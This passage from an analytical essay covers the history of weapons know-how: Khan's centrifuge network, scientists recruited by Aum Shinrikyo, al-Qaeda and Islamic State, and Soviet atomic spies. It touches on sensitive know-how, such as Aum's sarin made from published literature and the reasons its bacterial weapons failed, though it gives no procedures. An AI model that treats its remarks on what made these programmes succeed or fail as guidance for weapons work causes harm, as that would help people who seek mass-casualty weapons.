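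How much Pakistan's government approved is still disputed. Khan confessed in 2004, taking the blame himself, and received a pardon followed by several years of house arrest. He later claimed he had only followed orders. At a discussion reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), Albright said he thought officials had given some support to the centrifuge transfers to North Korea but had not sanctioned those to Libya or most of those to Iran. In an earlier talk, summarised in the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, he said the government knew about Khan's illicit business and ignored it because its own weapons programme depended on him.

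### What the customers received

Most of what the network sold was hardware. Libya received twenty assembled centrifuges of an early Pakistani type in 1997, with parts for another 200. In September 2000 it received two of a later type, then ordered 5,000 more and soon raised the order to 10,000. The network acted as a middleman and spread the manufacturing and shipping across firms in thirteen countries. Large deliveries began in December 2002 but included no rotating parts, so Libya could not have completed a single machine from them. Libya also bought a precision workshop, presumably to make some parts itself.

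The network supplied drawings and manuals along with the hardware. Iran got centrifuge blueprints in about 1987. Libya got some in January 1991 and set up a scientific committee to assess them. The Libyans later told the IAEA the information had not been worth what they paid. In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also supplied Libya with documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon, some of which apparently came from the Chinese material. Libya said it never worked on them, and the IAEA found no sign that it had.

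The network also ran training courses, though the public evidence is thin. In 2004 the IAEA mentioned that Libyans had received centrifuge-related training in Africa, Asia, Europe, the Middle East and South-East Asia. The Taipei Times (2004) reported a diplomat's comment that this probably referred to South Africa, Pakistan, Dubai and Malaysia. In this account, the evidence for the often-mentioned courses in Dubai is therefore one unnamed diplomat's interpretation of a vague sentence. Dubai is a plausible location, since the network stored and forwarded goods there. Albright and Rietz also mention people who trained the Libyans and were never tried. These sources do not show how long the courses lasted or what the Libyans could do afterwards.

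Continuing advice is even harder to trace. The Swiss defendants admitted supplying expertise as well as goods, so Libya presumably had people it could ask. But the IAEA's account of Libya's dealings with Khan mostly covers deliveries and documents. It mentions no adviser based in Libya, whereas Khan worked on site in Pakistan.

From the early 1980s until 1992, a resident foreign adviser helped Libyan technicians develop a centrifuge, but they had not got one to work by then. They first succeeded in October 2000, with a machine of the type that Khan had sold them. The IAEA had few documents from the earlier period and could say only that Libya's account did not contradict its own findings. The adviser may have been a poor one, or may have lacked good parts and staff, but ten years of personal help achieved less in Libya than a delivery of finished machines.

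Libya is widely reported to have paid about $100 million in total. It gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments, but the closing report states no total, so the figure is unconfirmed.

### The Tinner family

The Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner began supplying Khan with equipment in the 1970s, and his sons Urs and Marco later joined him. The Tinners were skilled engineers, but they still needed considerable technical help from Khan's side before they could make centrifuge parts and teach others about them. The know-how that reached Libya had therefore passed from URENCO to Khan, and then from Khan's people to the Tinners, so a mistake or omission at any stage could be passed on to Libya.

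In September 2012 the three admitted before Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court that they had knowingly helped Libya's nuclear weapons effort from the late 1990s until June 2003. The judges presented evidence that the family had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, 22.5 million of it from B. S. A. Tahir, Khan's deputy. If most of that came from Libya's payments, a total of around $100 million is not implausible.

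By then the Tinners had also worked for the CIA. In June 2003 they signed a $1 million contract with one of its front companies. Friedrich suggested in court that they had begun cooperating that year, but according to press reports Urs had been helping the agency since about 2000. Neither version impressed the judges, who thought the family had acted mainly because they feared the consequences of refusing and wanted money at a time when Tahir was slow to pay.

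Because of the CIA connection, the Swiss government came under American pressure and secretly ordered the destruction of about 900,000 computer files from the case. Enough copies survived elsewhere for a prosecution, but historians have lost much of the best evidence of what the network's members knew and taught.

All three went free under a plea bargain. Urs and Marco had already served their sentences while awaiting trial, and their father's was suspended. *The Express Tribune*, in *Switzerland sentences three AQ Khan network affiliates* (2012), reports sentences of 50 months for Urs, 41 for Marco and 24 for their father. Albright and Rietz agree on Urs but give Marco 2.4 years, perhaps a misprint for 3.4 (41 months). Wagner (2025), in *3 Lessons From Switzerland’s Weak Punishment of Nuclear Smugglers*, considers these punishments mild for the scale of the crime. Few others in the network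 were punished more severely, and courts in Germany, South Africa and Switzerland convicted only a handful of its more than fifty key people.

### The *BBC China* and Libya's disclosure

American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. They penetrated the network, including a Malaysian company that made centrifuge parts, and followed a shipment of parts from the factory. In October 2003 the authorities diverted the German-owned ship *BBC China* on its way to Libya and seized the parts it was carrying.

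Libya had already been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since that spring, but the seizure made further denial pointless. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors who arrived the following month found much of the equipment, including the workshop, still in its boxes. Libya's records and suppliers then exposed the rest of the network, and Khan confessed within weeks.

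### Why the customers fared so differently

| Programme | First drawings or major supplies | Expertise at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1975 | Khan and a large staff | Design completed in about six years; highly enriched uranium for its weapons |
| Iran | About 1987 | Capable graduates, many trained abroad | First complete group of centrifuges working in 2006 |
| Libya | 1991 | Few specialists, weak industry | One machine tested by 2000, no plant |
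| North Korea | Late 1990s | Engineers with experience of plutonium production | Making its own centrifuge parts, probably by 2009 |

Poor goods caused some of the delay. Iran and Libya both started with the early Pakistani machine, which Montgomery describes as a weak design sold with used and broken parts. Iran also judged the machine poor but could not test a new centrifuge design until 2009. North Korea chose the later Pakistani type from the start and soon made the parts at home. However, poor goods cannot explain why Iran ended up with a plant and Libya did not, since both bought the same machine.

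Iran had more time. By its own account, it spent the years from 1985 to 1997 just trying to get a centrifuge to run. Libya successfully tested its first one three years after the 1997 delivery, so by that measure it was not slow. But Iran seems to have been ahead if each programme is measured from when it received its first drawings. In 1999, twelve years after receiving them, Iran was carrying out small tests with uranium gas. Libya gave up its programme twelve years after its first drawings and, by its account, had never put uranium into a centrifuge. A United Nations embargo had delayed it by about three years in that time. Iran's lead does not seem large enough to have made Libya's failure certain, and the comparison might look quite different had Gaddafi kept going until 2010.

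How Iran used its time depended on its engineers. It had graduates of its own universities and, as Carrigan notes, hundreds of scientists and engineers who had trained at Russian reactor sites. Such training produces people who can investigate why a centrifuge has failed, though it does not teach them to build one. Libya had few such people, as its official had told Khan in 1984. When IAEA inspectors later toured Libyan research institutes and universities, they concluded that the country could not design or make components for a nuclear weapon.

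Khan blamed his customers, saying that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how." He was not impartial, since his customers had reason to complain about the goods. His claim also fits Libya better than Iran, which later trained the manpower and built the infrastructure.

Management probably made things worse in Libya. The government repeatedly reorganised the bodies in charge of the programme between 1986 and 2003, and doubled its order for the newer machines before it had a single complete group of the older ones. It also may not have wanted a bomb very badly. Montgomery mentions the possibility that Gaddafi saw the programme at least partly as a bargaining chip, in which case unassembled equipment would have served him almost as well as a working plant. Pakistan's programme also suffered from rivalry and weak supervision,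 but it succeeded.

Local engineers with enough years to learn are the best single explanation of the difference, though poor goods account for much of the delay that Iran and Libya shared. Four cases cannot settle the matter, because the possible causes occurred together. A state with many engineers is also likely to run its projects better and choose better equipment. North Korea appears to fit, but outsiders know least about its programme. As late as July 2008, Physics Today reported no evidence of a North Korean enrichment plant. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed one to the visiting American scientist Siegfried Hecker.

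### Did the network save its customers time?

Montgomery first made his case in *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005), two years after the seizure. He reviewed the progress of Iran, North Korea and Libya and found that none had significantly shortened its development time. He attributed this to missing tacit knowledge, which he thought also explained the network's shape. A passage quoted by the blog Duck of Minerva argues that such networks take a hub-and-spoke form partly because tacit knowledge is hard to pass on. A customer who has not mastered the technology cannot teach it to the next customer, so everyone continues to depend on the hub. Governments can therefore do the most damage to the network by concentrating on the hub, in this case Pakistan.

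Later events are mostly consistent with his view. None of Khan's customers is publicly known to have taken over his centrifuge business after 2004. American officials said in 2008 that North Korea had helped Syria build a reactor, but if so, North Korea was selling technology it had mastered through its own plutonium programme.

In the 2025 essay Montgomery goes further and calls the spread of Khan's centrifuges a success for non-proliferation. He argues that the customers chose them to save time but ended up taking longer. Because they all used similar parts, intelligence agencies also learned which orders to watch for, and knowledge of the machines later helped the saboteurs who attacked Iran's plant with the Stuxnet computer virus. He expects newer technologies, including AI, to meet similar obstacles, although he mostly discusses AI as a way to find hidden programmes.

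Other scholars take the danger more seriously. Braun and Chyba's *Proliferation Rings* (2004) treated nuclear trade among developing countries as a serious new threat to the non-proliferation system. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig distinguishes ordinary help, such as work on a civilian power reactor, from "sensitive nuclear assistance", which he considers much more dangerous. Sensitive assistance includes enrichment technology and weapon designs, both of which Khan sold.

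The slow progress of Khan's customers does not necessarily show that his help was useless. Montgomery himself observes that the states that ask for help are often those least able to use it. If so, Khan's customers would have been slower than self-reliant states even with excellent help. The proper comparison is with the same state without Khan. For Libya, the closest available comparison is its own record before 1992, when it could not make one centrifuge run. It got further with Khan's machines, though it was still far from a bomb.

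Nobody can say whether buying from Khan sped up Iran's programme, because that depends on what Iran would have done otherwise. If it had developed a simple centrifuge by itself, as many states have, it might have enriched uranium sooner. But Iran bought from Khan because it lacked confidence in its own industry, so without him it might equally have put off the attempt for years.

The date of the judgement also matters. In 2005 Iran had no complete group of centrifuges in operation, and North Korea had no known enrichment plant. Within five years both countries had them, using machines descended from the designs Khan sold. Montgomery accepts that North Korea's centrifuges have probably enlarged its stockpile, but points out that its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the network did not bring that test forward. His argument is therefore strong for North Korea's first bomb but much weaker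 for the later ones.

The network's electronic files may also outlast it. The IAEA found that much of the sensitive information, including information on weapon design, existed in electronic form, and that some members of the network held documents more recent than a related one found in Iran. The agency could remove Libya's centrifuges, but it could not know how many copies of the files remained. A future buyer would still need engineers who understood them.

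## Terrorist groups that recruited scientists

Three terrorist groups got scientists to work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons: the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Terrorist groups mostly lack what Khan's known customers had as governments, such as embassies, ports and engineers they could send on courses. Aum killed 21 people in two attacks with the nerve agent sarin, but its biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. Islamic State used chemical weapons repeatedly in Iraq and Syria. Al-Qaeda had two scientists working on anthrax by 2001, but nobody has shown publicly that they produced a weapon.

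### How Aum Shinrikyo came to have scientists

Most of what outsiders know about Aum's weapons work comes from people who took part in it. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with and letters from the cult's former leaders, some of them on death row in Tokyo. Prison interviews lasted an hour at most, and the authorities allowed no recordings. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, refused to take part in the research, and Japan executed him in 2018. The account of his work therefore comes from colleagues, who may have found it convenient to blame him.

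Aum began in 1984 as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Chizuo Matsumoto, a partially sighted acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara and taught that the world was about to end. He had about 35 followers in early 1986 and about 4,000 by the end of 1989. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia.

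Aum Shinrikyo's money came largely from its members. Anyone who took vows as a monk or nun handed over everything they owned, and 390 people had done so by the end of 1989. New members could pay several thousand dollars to drink a vial of Asahara's blood, one of several rituals Endo had suggested. In 1990 the cult spent about $7 million on a campaign for the Japanese parliament, in which Asahara won 1,783 votes, and lost another $1.5 million when one of his lieutenants ran off with it. Yet within a few years it could afford a sarin factory that cost an estimated $30 million.

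Many Aum members came from universities where Asahara had lectured. Others found him through *Twilight Zone*, a magazine about the paranormal, which printed a photograph of him apparently levitating in 1985. The scientists among them often wanted a rational explanation for an experience that had shaken them, and Aum told them that science could test and prove spiritual claims. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a newly qualified doctor, wanted to understand the trances he fell into without any training. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics and worked as a researcher at Kobe Steel before he read the cult's publications on yoga and psychic powers. He left the company in 1987 and became Asahara's chief scientist.

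Masami Tsuchiya, a chemistry student at the University of Tsukuba, had an out-of-body experience at his first session in 1989 while looking at Asahara's photograph. In 1991 his parents locked him in the family home to keep him away from the cult. He escaped at the end of the summer, took his vows and spent the next year on religious practice.

These men joined Aum for religious reasons, most of them before its first biological work in spring 1990. When Asahara wanted weapons, he turned to the graduates he already had. Conversion is a cheap way to recruit experts, since believers work for nothing and seldom resign, but Asahara could not choose what his converts had studied.

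### Endo's bacteria and Tsuchiya's sarin

Endo had a degree in agricultural and veterinary science and was studying viruses at Kyoto University when he joined the cult in 1987. He never finished his training, and Asahara wanted him to make weapons based on bacteria, which require different skills. After the election defeat in 1990, the cult tried to produce botulinum toxin, a nerve poison made by certain bacteria. Danzig and colleagues estimate that it produced up to 450 tonnes of liquid. Members sprayed some of it around Tokyo from trucks, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and almost drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

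Endo's second attempt was with anthrax. ICSA, an organisation that studies cults, traces it to a question Asahara asked him in summer 1992. A year later, members sprayed the product from a cult building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the stench, and the police visited. Years later, genetic tests matched the bacteria to a harmless strain that vets use as a vaccine. Two former leaders told Danzig's team that everyone involved had known which strain it was, but had believed Endo when he said genetic engineering had made it deadly. Nakagawa recalled that by August 1993 Asahara was losing interest in Endo's weapons and turning to chemical ones.

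Tsuchiya's training suited his task much better. He had specialised in physical and organic chemistry and was far more skilled than Endo, though he ranked lower in the cult. Tsuchiya said that in June 1993 Murai told him Aum might come under chemical attack and asked him to find out how to detect one. He was on trial for murder, so he had a motive to describe the work as defensive. He read the published literature in his university's library, chose to study sarin and made a small amount within about a month.

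Murai then asked for about 70 tonnes of sarin. Aum built a factory at its headquarters near Mount Fuji and eventually assigned 100 members to it. Japan's Ministry of Justice says the plant was nearly complete and operated from November 1993 to late December 1994. Danzig and colleagues report that only the early stages of the process ever worked there. A handful of members made the sarin that killed people in much smaller batches in a laboratory.

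In June 1994 Aum released sarin in Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule on a case against the cult. The judges survived, but eight other people died and about 200 were injured. The police suspected a local resident who had weedkiller at home. In March 1995 Aum learned that the police were about to raid its buildings, and Asahara ordered an attack on the Tokyo underground. Tsuchiya and others had about two days to prepare. Their sarin was roughly half as strong as that used in Matsumoto, but it killed 13 people. The usual figure of more than 6,000 injured mostly consists of people who sought compensation, and Danzig and colleagues think a few hundred suffered serious physical harm.

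They also think chemistry would have had the advantage even if Endo had been as able as Tsuchiya. They argue that a chemist with ordinary training can learn much of what he needs from publications, while working with an unfamiliar bacterium takes more tacit knowledge. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when the first edition appeared, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Chemists can also measure the strength of a product in about an hour, whereas Aum's leaders never knew for certain what Endo's bacteria could do.

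That seems right, but Aum had one gifted chemist and one poorly matched biologist, so its record alone cannot show how much of the difference in results came from the difficulty of the two subjects and how much from the ability of the two men.

### Would Russian experts have made the difference?

Aum had an office in Russia and bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. In autumn 1994 it tried but failed to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers to get its sarin factory running. Its own scientists were mostly young and inexperienced, so Aum may have fallen short because it could not persuade any Russian experts to join.

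This is plausible for the factory. Nakagawa blamed its problems on Murai and Kazuyoshi Takizawa, who he thought did not know how to manage such a large project and tried to run a laboratory process at industrial scale without adapting it. An engineer who had worked in a Soviet plant would probably have seen the mistake. But Nakagawa also believed that Aum would have reached mass production by itself within a few years. If he was right, the Russians would mainly have saved Aum time, much as German advisers did for Iraq's centrifuge programme.

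Aum's own members developed its most successful weapon, and their laboratory work did not depend on Russians. Some investigators suspected that Tsuchiya had a Russian method, but he denied it, and Danzig and colleagues found no evidence for it. They allow that Russian information may have helped with the design of the factory.

The dates alone rule out this explanation for the biological programme, because Aum approached the Russian engineers more than a year after the anthrax attacks had failed. It also wanted them for chemical work. Endo's training is a better explanation. A professor at his old university told Danzig's team that even a skilled colleague had needed six months at the Pasteur Institute in Paris to learn one technique that Endo may have attempted. As far as anyone knows, Endo had only the published papers. An experienced bacteriologist, or possibly a chatbot, might have warned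 him that his plan was unlikely to work.

Aum then rushed, which made a weak programme useless. It twice began mass production without confirming that its product was dangerous. Asahara told his followers to build a sprayer rather than wait two months for one from Europe, and it broke down repeatedly. Nakagawa had tested the botulinum product on mice and found no sign of the toxin, although a few mice died, which left some doubt. A well-run laboratory would have stopped at that point and looked for the fault.

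Aum's hierarchy made it hard for anyone to insist on such a pause, because Asahara gave authority to people whose devotion he trusted. In December 1993 Takizawa told Murai that a truck he had designed to spread sarin would catch fire. Murai overruled him, the truck caught fire during an attack, and the sarin almost killed one of the two attackers. Endo kept promoting his own weapons to protect his position. In November 1993 the cult used sarin and botulinum together in an attack on the leader of a rival religious movement, apparently because Endo wanted a share of the credit, but both weapons failed.

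Secrecy also damaged the programme. The leaders did most of the important work themselves, and when police arrested three of them over a land purchase in 1990, the others panicked and dismantled the weapons facilities. Danzig and colleagues conclude that secrecy protected the programme but cut it off from skills it could have used. Endo also avoided ordering bacteria through normal channels for fear of being traced.

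Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, had already asked why a group with such resources and such dedicated people failed. Bleek attributes the failure to several problems, not all of which were needed to cause it. If Endo had obtained a dangerous strain, he would probably have had trouble growing it, and if he had grown it, the sprayers would probably have failed.

A veteran of the Soviet biological programme might have removed one or two of these obstacles, but he would have had to take orders from Murai or Endo. Endo's training was poorly suited to his task, which is the most likely reason the bacteria were harmless. The cult's management is the most likely reason the work continued for years anyway. The lack of Russian experts mattered much less, except at the factory.

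### Al-Qaeda's two anthrax scientists

Aum already had scientists when it found a use for them, whereas al-Qaeda had to look for them. In 1999 its future leader Ayman al-Zawahiri, a surgeon, recruited Rauf Ahmad, a microbiologist at a government research council in Pakistan. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2010) describes letters from Ahmad to al-Zawahiri that were found in a half-built laboratory near Kandahar and at a nearby training camp. In the first, written from Europe in 1999, Ahmad reported on a conference about biological agents and claimed to have visited a high-security laboratory, apparently in Britain.

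Ahmad suited al-Qaeda's needs better than Endo had suited Aum's. *U.S. stymied in al-Qaeda anthrax case* quotes Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist who reviewed the documents, as saying that Ahmad "at least understood the professional procedures and methods". Leitenberg thought Ahmad might, in theory, have got it right if he had kept trying in the laboratory. This is a judgement about what Ahmad might have learned, since nobody has shown that he had ever worked on a weapon.

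The second scientist was Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army with an American degree in biological sciences. The CIA's former director George Tenet writes in his memoirs (reprinted in part as Scoop's *Excerpt*) that Sufaat got the job through Hambali, the main link between al-Qaeda and its South-East Asian allies. Hambali introduced him to al-Zawahiri in 2000 as the man who could lead the biological work. Sufaat called himself the "CEO" of the anthrax programme. He had excellent standing as a militant, but no public record suggests he had experience with dangerous bacteria.

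Al-Zawahiri had the two men work separately on a laboratory and on getting anthrax, according to a former American official's report summarised by Deccan Herald. Neither could give the other away if he talked, but they also could not check each other's work, a problem that secrecy also caused at Aum.

Sources disagree about how far they got. The former official's report says they had both a laboratory and deadly strains before September 2001, and Harmouch's (2026) history of al-Qaeda's weapons efforts also says they obtained strains. Coalition troops who searched Kandahar found simple laboratories but no sign that anyone had produced a weapon there. American officials have hinted at further evidence but have not published it. Even if al-Qaeda had a deadly strain, Aum's experience suggests that it still had much of the work to do.

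The American invasion in October 2001 ended their work after about two years, so it is impossible to say whether Ahmad or Sufaat would have succeeded with more time. Malaysia arrested Sufaat when he returned home that December and held him until November 2008. The American investigation of Ahmad stalled in Pakistan.

With both men gone, al-Qaeda had no obvious replacement. The Los Angeles Times article *Al Qaeda is said to focus again on WMD* reported in 2008 that an Egyptian known as Abu Khabab had come to lead the weapons programme. He was a chemical engineer who had taught hundreds of recruits to use explosives and crude poisons. According to intelligence officials, he had no formal training in biological or nuclear weapons, but he had known al-Zawahiri since the 1980s.

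### The meetings with Pakistani nuclear scientists

Al-Qaeda made its nuclear contacts through religion and charity. Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed had retired from Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission and set up Ummah Tameer-e-Nau, a group that said it did relief work in Afghanistan. In August 2001 they met Osama bin Laden and al-Zawahiri in Afghanistan and discussed nuclear weapons.

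Mahmood had worked on uranium enrichment and later on a plutonium reactor, and Majeed specialised in nuclear fuel. Neither is known to have designed a weapon. Their knowledge would have been useful to a state with a nuclear industry, but al-Qaeda had no plant for them to run. Mahmood's strong religious convictions made him willing to meet bin Laden, but they could also make him less reliable as a scientist. He had proposed that djinns, the spirits of Islamic tradition, could be a source of energy.

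Pakistan detained the two men that autumn and later released them without trial. By most accounts, the conversation did not go beyond what a bomb would require. The meetings show that al-Qaeda wanted such advice and that at least two people from a real nuclear programme were willing to meet with it, but not that anyone passed on usable know-how. That risk would have grown if the two men had gone on to introduce former colleagues.

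An earlier purchase suggests how much al-Qaeda needed an expert to judge what it was buying. Harmouch writes that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s, and that testers in Cyprus pronounced it genuine. Most genuine uranium is useless in a bomb without enrichment, so a buyer would also have to know to ask whether it was enriched.

### Islamic State and the University of Mosul

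In June 2014 Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second city, along with its university. For about three years it could recruit scientists openly on territory it governed, which Aum and al-Qaeda could not do. The UN set up a team, UNITAD, to collect evidence of the group's crimes. According to its factsheet, the team found that Islamic State had seized the university's laboratories, equipment and chemicals and put scientists to work there on chemical weapons.

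UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use* reports that ISIL's committee in charge of all weapons manufacturing received more than $1 million a month, plus extra funds for raw materials. Payroll records list over 1,000 fighters in production, hundreds of whom went to the chemical programme. ISIL advertised for scientists and technicians and drew people from countries including the United States, France, Britain and Belgium.

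Far fewer of these people seem to have been experts. Christian Ritscher, then the head of UNITAD, told the Security Council about "small teams of qualified technical and scientific experts", some of them from abroad (Global Issues, *‘Turning point’ reached for survivors of ISIL crimes in Iraq*, 2021). He said the newcomers made the programme more varied and sophisticated. The Arms Control Association reports that Iraqi and foreign scientists and medical professionals first worked on chlorine seized from water treatment plants, and that laboratories later developed sulphur mustard, a blister agent from the First World War. UNITAD also reported tests of biological agents on prisoners.

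Veterans of Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons programme were obvious recruits, and newspapers often credit them with the results, but it is hard to tell how many were recruited. The best-known case is Sulayman al-Afari, whom American special forces captured near Mosul in February 2016. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, recorded him under the name al-Bakkar as a purported chemical weapons expert and former member of Saddam's programme. Al-Afari later told *The Washington Post* that he was a geologist and that his job had been to organise supplies and equip workshops (interview reposted by Nuova Resistenza, 2019). He said his colleagues included chemists, a biologist and at least one technician who had worked for Saddam.

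Al-Afari was a prisoner, so he had good reason to play down his expertise. But he admitted to a serious part in making a chemical weapon, and such an organisation could plausibly include a geologist who can run a supply chain. If his account is accurate, the first reports mistook a manager for a weapons scientist. Similar mistakes could inflate other estimates of how many of Saddam's experts joined the group.

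The programme continued after al-Afari's capture. SIPRI cites reports that an Iraqi doctor known as Abu Shaima, who was thought to have worked at the University of Baghdad under Saddam, took his place. In March 2016, within weeks of the capture, Islamic State fired chemical rockets at the town of Taza Khurmatu. The programme had also continued after an American-led air strike in January 2015 killed Abu Malik, whom the US military identified as a former engineer in Saddam's programme. That August, the group's fighters used sulphur mustard in both Syria and Iraq.

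These attacks show only that the group could keep using weapons, not whether it would have worked faster or made something deadlier if both men had stayed. Islamic State is not known to have used a nerve agent, although Saddam's programme had produced them in quantity and Tsuchiya had made one from the literature. Losing territory had a clearer effect, as the group's recorded chemical attacks largely stopped after it lost Mosul in 2017, along with the university and most of the workshops.

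Lucey (2021), in *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors*, compared Islamic State with Aum on factors including technical experts, money, production facilities and leadership. He singled out a safe place to work and the ability to change technical approach as making a chemical weapons effort more likely. Two groups are too few to rank causes with much confidence, but the conclusion fits Islamic State, which could replace individual experts more easily than it could replace a city, and which settled for agents its staff could handle.

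UNITAD gathered extensive documentary evidence, but its findings are investigators' conclusions, not verdicts on individual scientists. Its mandate ended in September 2024. Global Issues' *Iraq* (2023) reports Ritscher's warning to the Security Council that the team would have to leave some work unfinished.

### The doctor arrested in India in 2025

In November 2025 anti-terrorist police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested Ahmed Mohiuddin Saiyed, a 35-year-old from Hyderabad with a medical degree. They said he was carrying pistols and had been preparing to make ricin, a plant toxin, at home. The police also arrested two men who had allegedly delivered the pistols.

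India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) took over the case in January 2026 and filed charges in May. According to Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*, the agency alleges that Saiyed turned his home into a secret laboratory on instructions from an Islamic State handler abroad, who promised to make him the group's leader in South Asia. The alleged plan was to poison people in crowded public places. Hindustan Times' *Bioterror conspiracy case* says the other two are accused of handling money, weapons and reconnaissance, which suggests that only Saiyed had any scientific education.

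None of this is proven, and no verdict had been reported by early October 2026. A special court refused Saiyed bail in August 2026, reasoning that a professional doctor must have known how dangerous ricin is (Chavda 2026, in *અમદાવાદ*), but a bail hearing does not decide guilt. Police officers said Saiyed was still two stages away from producing the toxin. If so, the case cannot show whether he could have produced it.

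The prosecution's emphasis on Saiyed's profession may also exaggerate his relevant skill. He studied for his degree in China between 2008 and 2013, failed the exam that would have let him practise in India, and was giving online consultations and running a food outlet, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed*. A medical course teaches what a toxin does to the body but gives little practice in producing one, so he may have been close to what this report calls a novice with a science degree. If the allegations are true, his handler still lacked a toxin specialist despite having found a willing doctor.

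Other suspects with scientific training are accused of plots that made no obvious use of it. *NIA चार्जशीट में बड़ा खुलासा* (Rajput, September 2026) reported NIA charges that doctors at Al-Falah University, near Delhi, had groomed young people for suicide attacks. These too are allegations, and they concern the doctors' influence over recruits. A count of terrorists with scientific training would have to exclude such cases to measure the chemical or biological threat.

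### Why the right specialist seldom joined

Iraq could recruit German advisers with money alone, whether or not they admired Saddam Hussein, and as a government it could pay them through ordinary-looking contracts. A secret group has fewer candidates, because almost any expert it approaches may go to the police. It therefore prefers people who already share its beliefs, and few of them have the necessary training.

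Aum's membership gives a rough idea of how few experienced bacteriologists it could expect to recruit. At its height, about one person in 12,500 in Japan was a member. If 10,000 people in the country had the right bacteriological experience (an invented and probably generous figure) and joined at the same rate as everyone else, Aum could expect to recruit about one of them. Science graduates may have been more likely than average to join, which would raise the number. But about a dozen trusted leaders handled most of the weapons work, and a bacteriologist among the ordinary members could not have helped Endo unless Asahara let him into the secret.

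Because these groups have so few candidates, the weapons they can make depend largely on chance. Tsuchiya joined Aum because of a mystical experience and happened to be a very good chemist. If he had studied geology and Endo had trained in bacteriology, Aum might have killed nobody with sarin and come closer to killing people with anthrax.

Islamic State had less trouble recruiting scientists while it held territory, because it could advertise jobs, pay salaries and give orders to people who already worked in Mosul. Even so, much of what is known about its staff suggests they were a mixture of loyal managers, foreign volunteers and a few people with relevant experience.

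Among the scientists whose careers are known in some detail, only Tsuchiya clearly had the training his task required. Ahmad came fairly close, and most of the others had studied a related subject. Their leaders could trust them, and often could not tell how much the gap in training mattered.

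## Insiders who already had the skill and the access

Seiichi Endo had the wrong training and a harmless strain of bacteria, and Aum had to build his laboratory in secret. A scientist who already works in a sensitive laboratory may have none of these problems, because he has the skill, the materials are in the building, and nobody wonders why he is there. A recruited expert usually brings only the skill, so his employer has to find the rest. Iraq's German advisers knew how to build centrifuges, but Iraq still had to import the machines for making the parts.

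Some insiders pass what they know to others, who still have to build the weapon. Khan did this when he took URENCO's designs to Pakistan, but the best-documented informants are Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos. Other insiders act alone. The best-known person accused of doing so is Bruce Ivins, whom the American government blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001.

### What Fuchs and Hall gave the Soviet programme

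Soviet intelligence had a good source on the bomb before anyone at Los Alamos helped it. In October 1941 an agent in London passed on a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The Soviets did nothing with it for about a year, according to the historian David Holloway in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap.

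Fuchs, a German communist who had settled in Britain, went to Los Alamos in 1944. He described the Trinity bomb to the Soviets and warned them of a problem with plutonium that they could not have found themselves, because they had no plutonium to test. Hall, a Harvard prodigy, was 18 when he joined the project and 19 when he decided to help Moscow. The Spokesman-Review reported that the journalists Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel had concluded that Hall, not Fuchs, first revealed the principle on which the Trinity bomb worked. The two men reported separately, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other.

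In a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation (1995), Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, wrote that espionage had let his team skip many laborious stages. He could not tell most of his colleagues where the information came from. Many assumed that another secret group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for brilliant intuition.

After Fuchs passed on an American idea for a hydrogen bomb, Moscow set up two groups in 1948 to study how to make one. Yakov Zeldovich's group received Fuchs's material. Igor Tamm's group, which included the young Andrei Sakharov, did not. Sakharov thought of a different design, which the Soviet Union tested first, in August 1953. The Americans eventually abandoned the idea Fuchs had described. This was close to a controlled test of what his information was worth. One comparison between two groups of gifted physicists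 proves little, but it illustrates how an insider can only pass on what his colleagues believe at the time, which may be wrong.

### How much time the spies saved

Estimates of the time saved are close. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated it at one to two years in November 1950, in a newspaper report headed *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Georgy Flerov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet bomb, later said "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years.

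Dean had some reason to exaggerate, since a spy was a convenient explanation for a Soviet bomb that had surprised Washington. Flerov had a motive to understate the figure. Their near agreement is mildly reassuring, but neither explained how he reached his estimate, and later writers may simply have repeated the early ones. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can give a reliable figure, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the intelligence and repeated all the work themselves.

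I would expect the truth to lie nearer the bottom of the range than the top.

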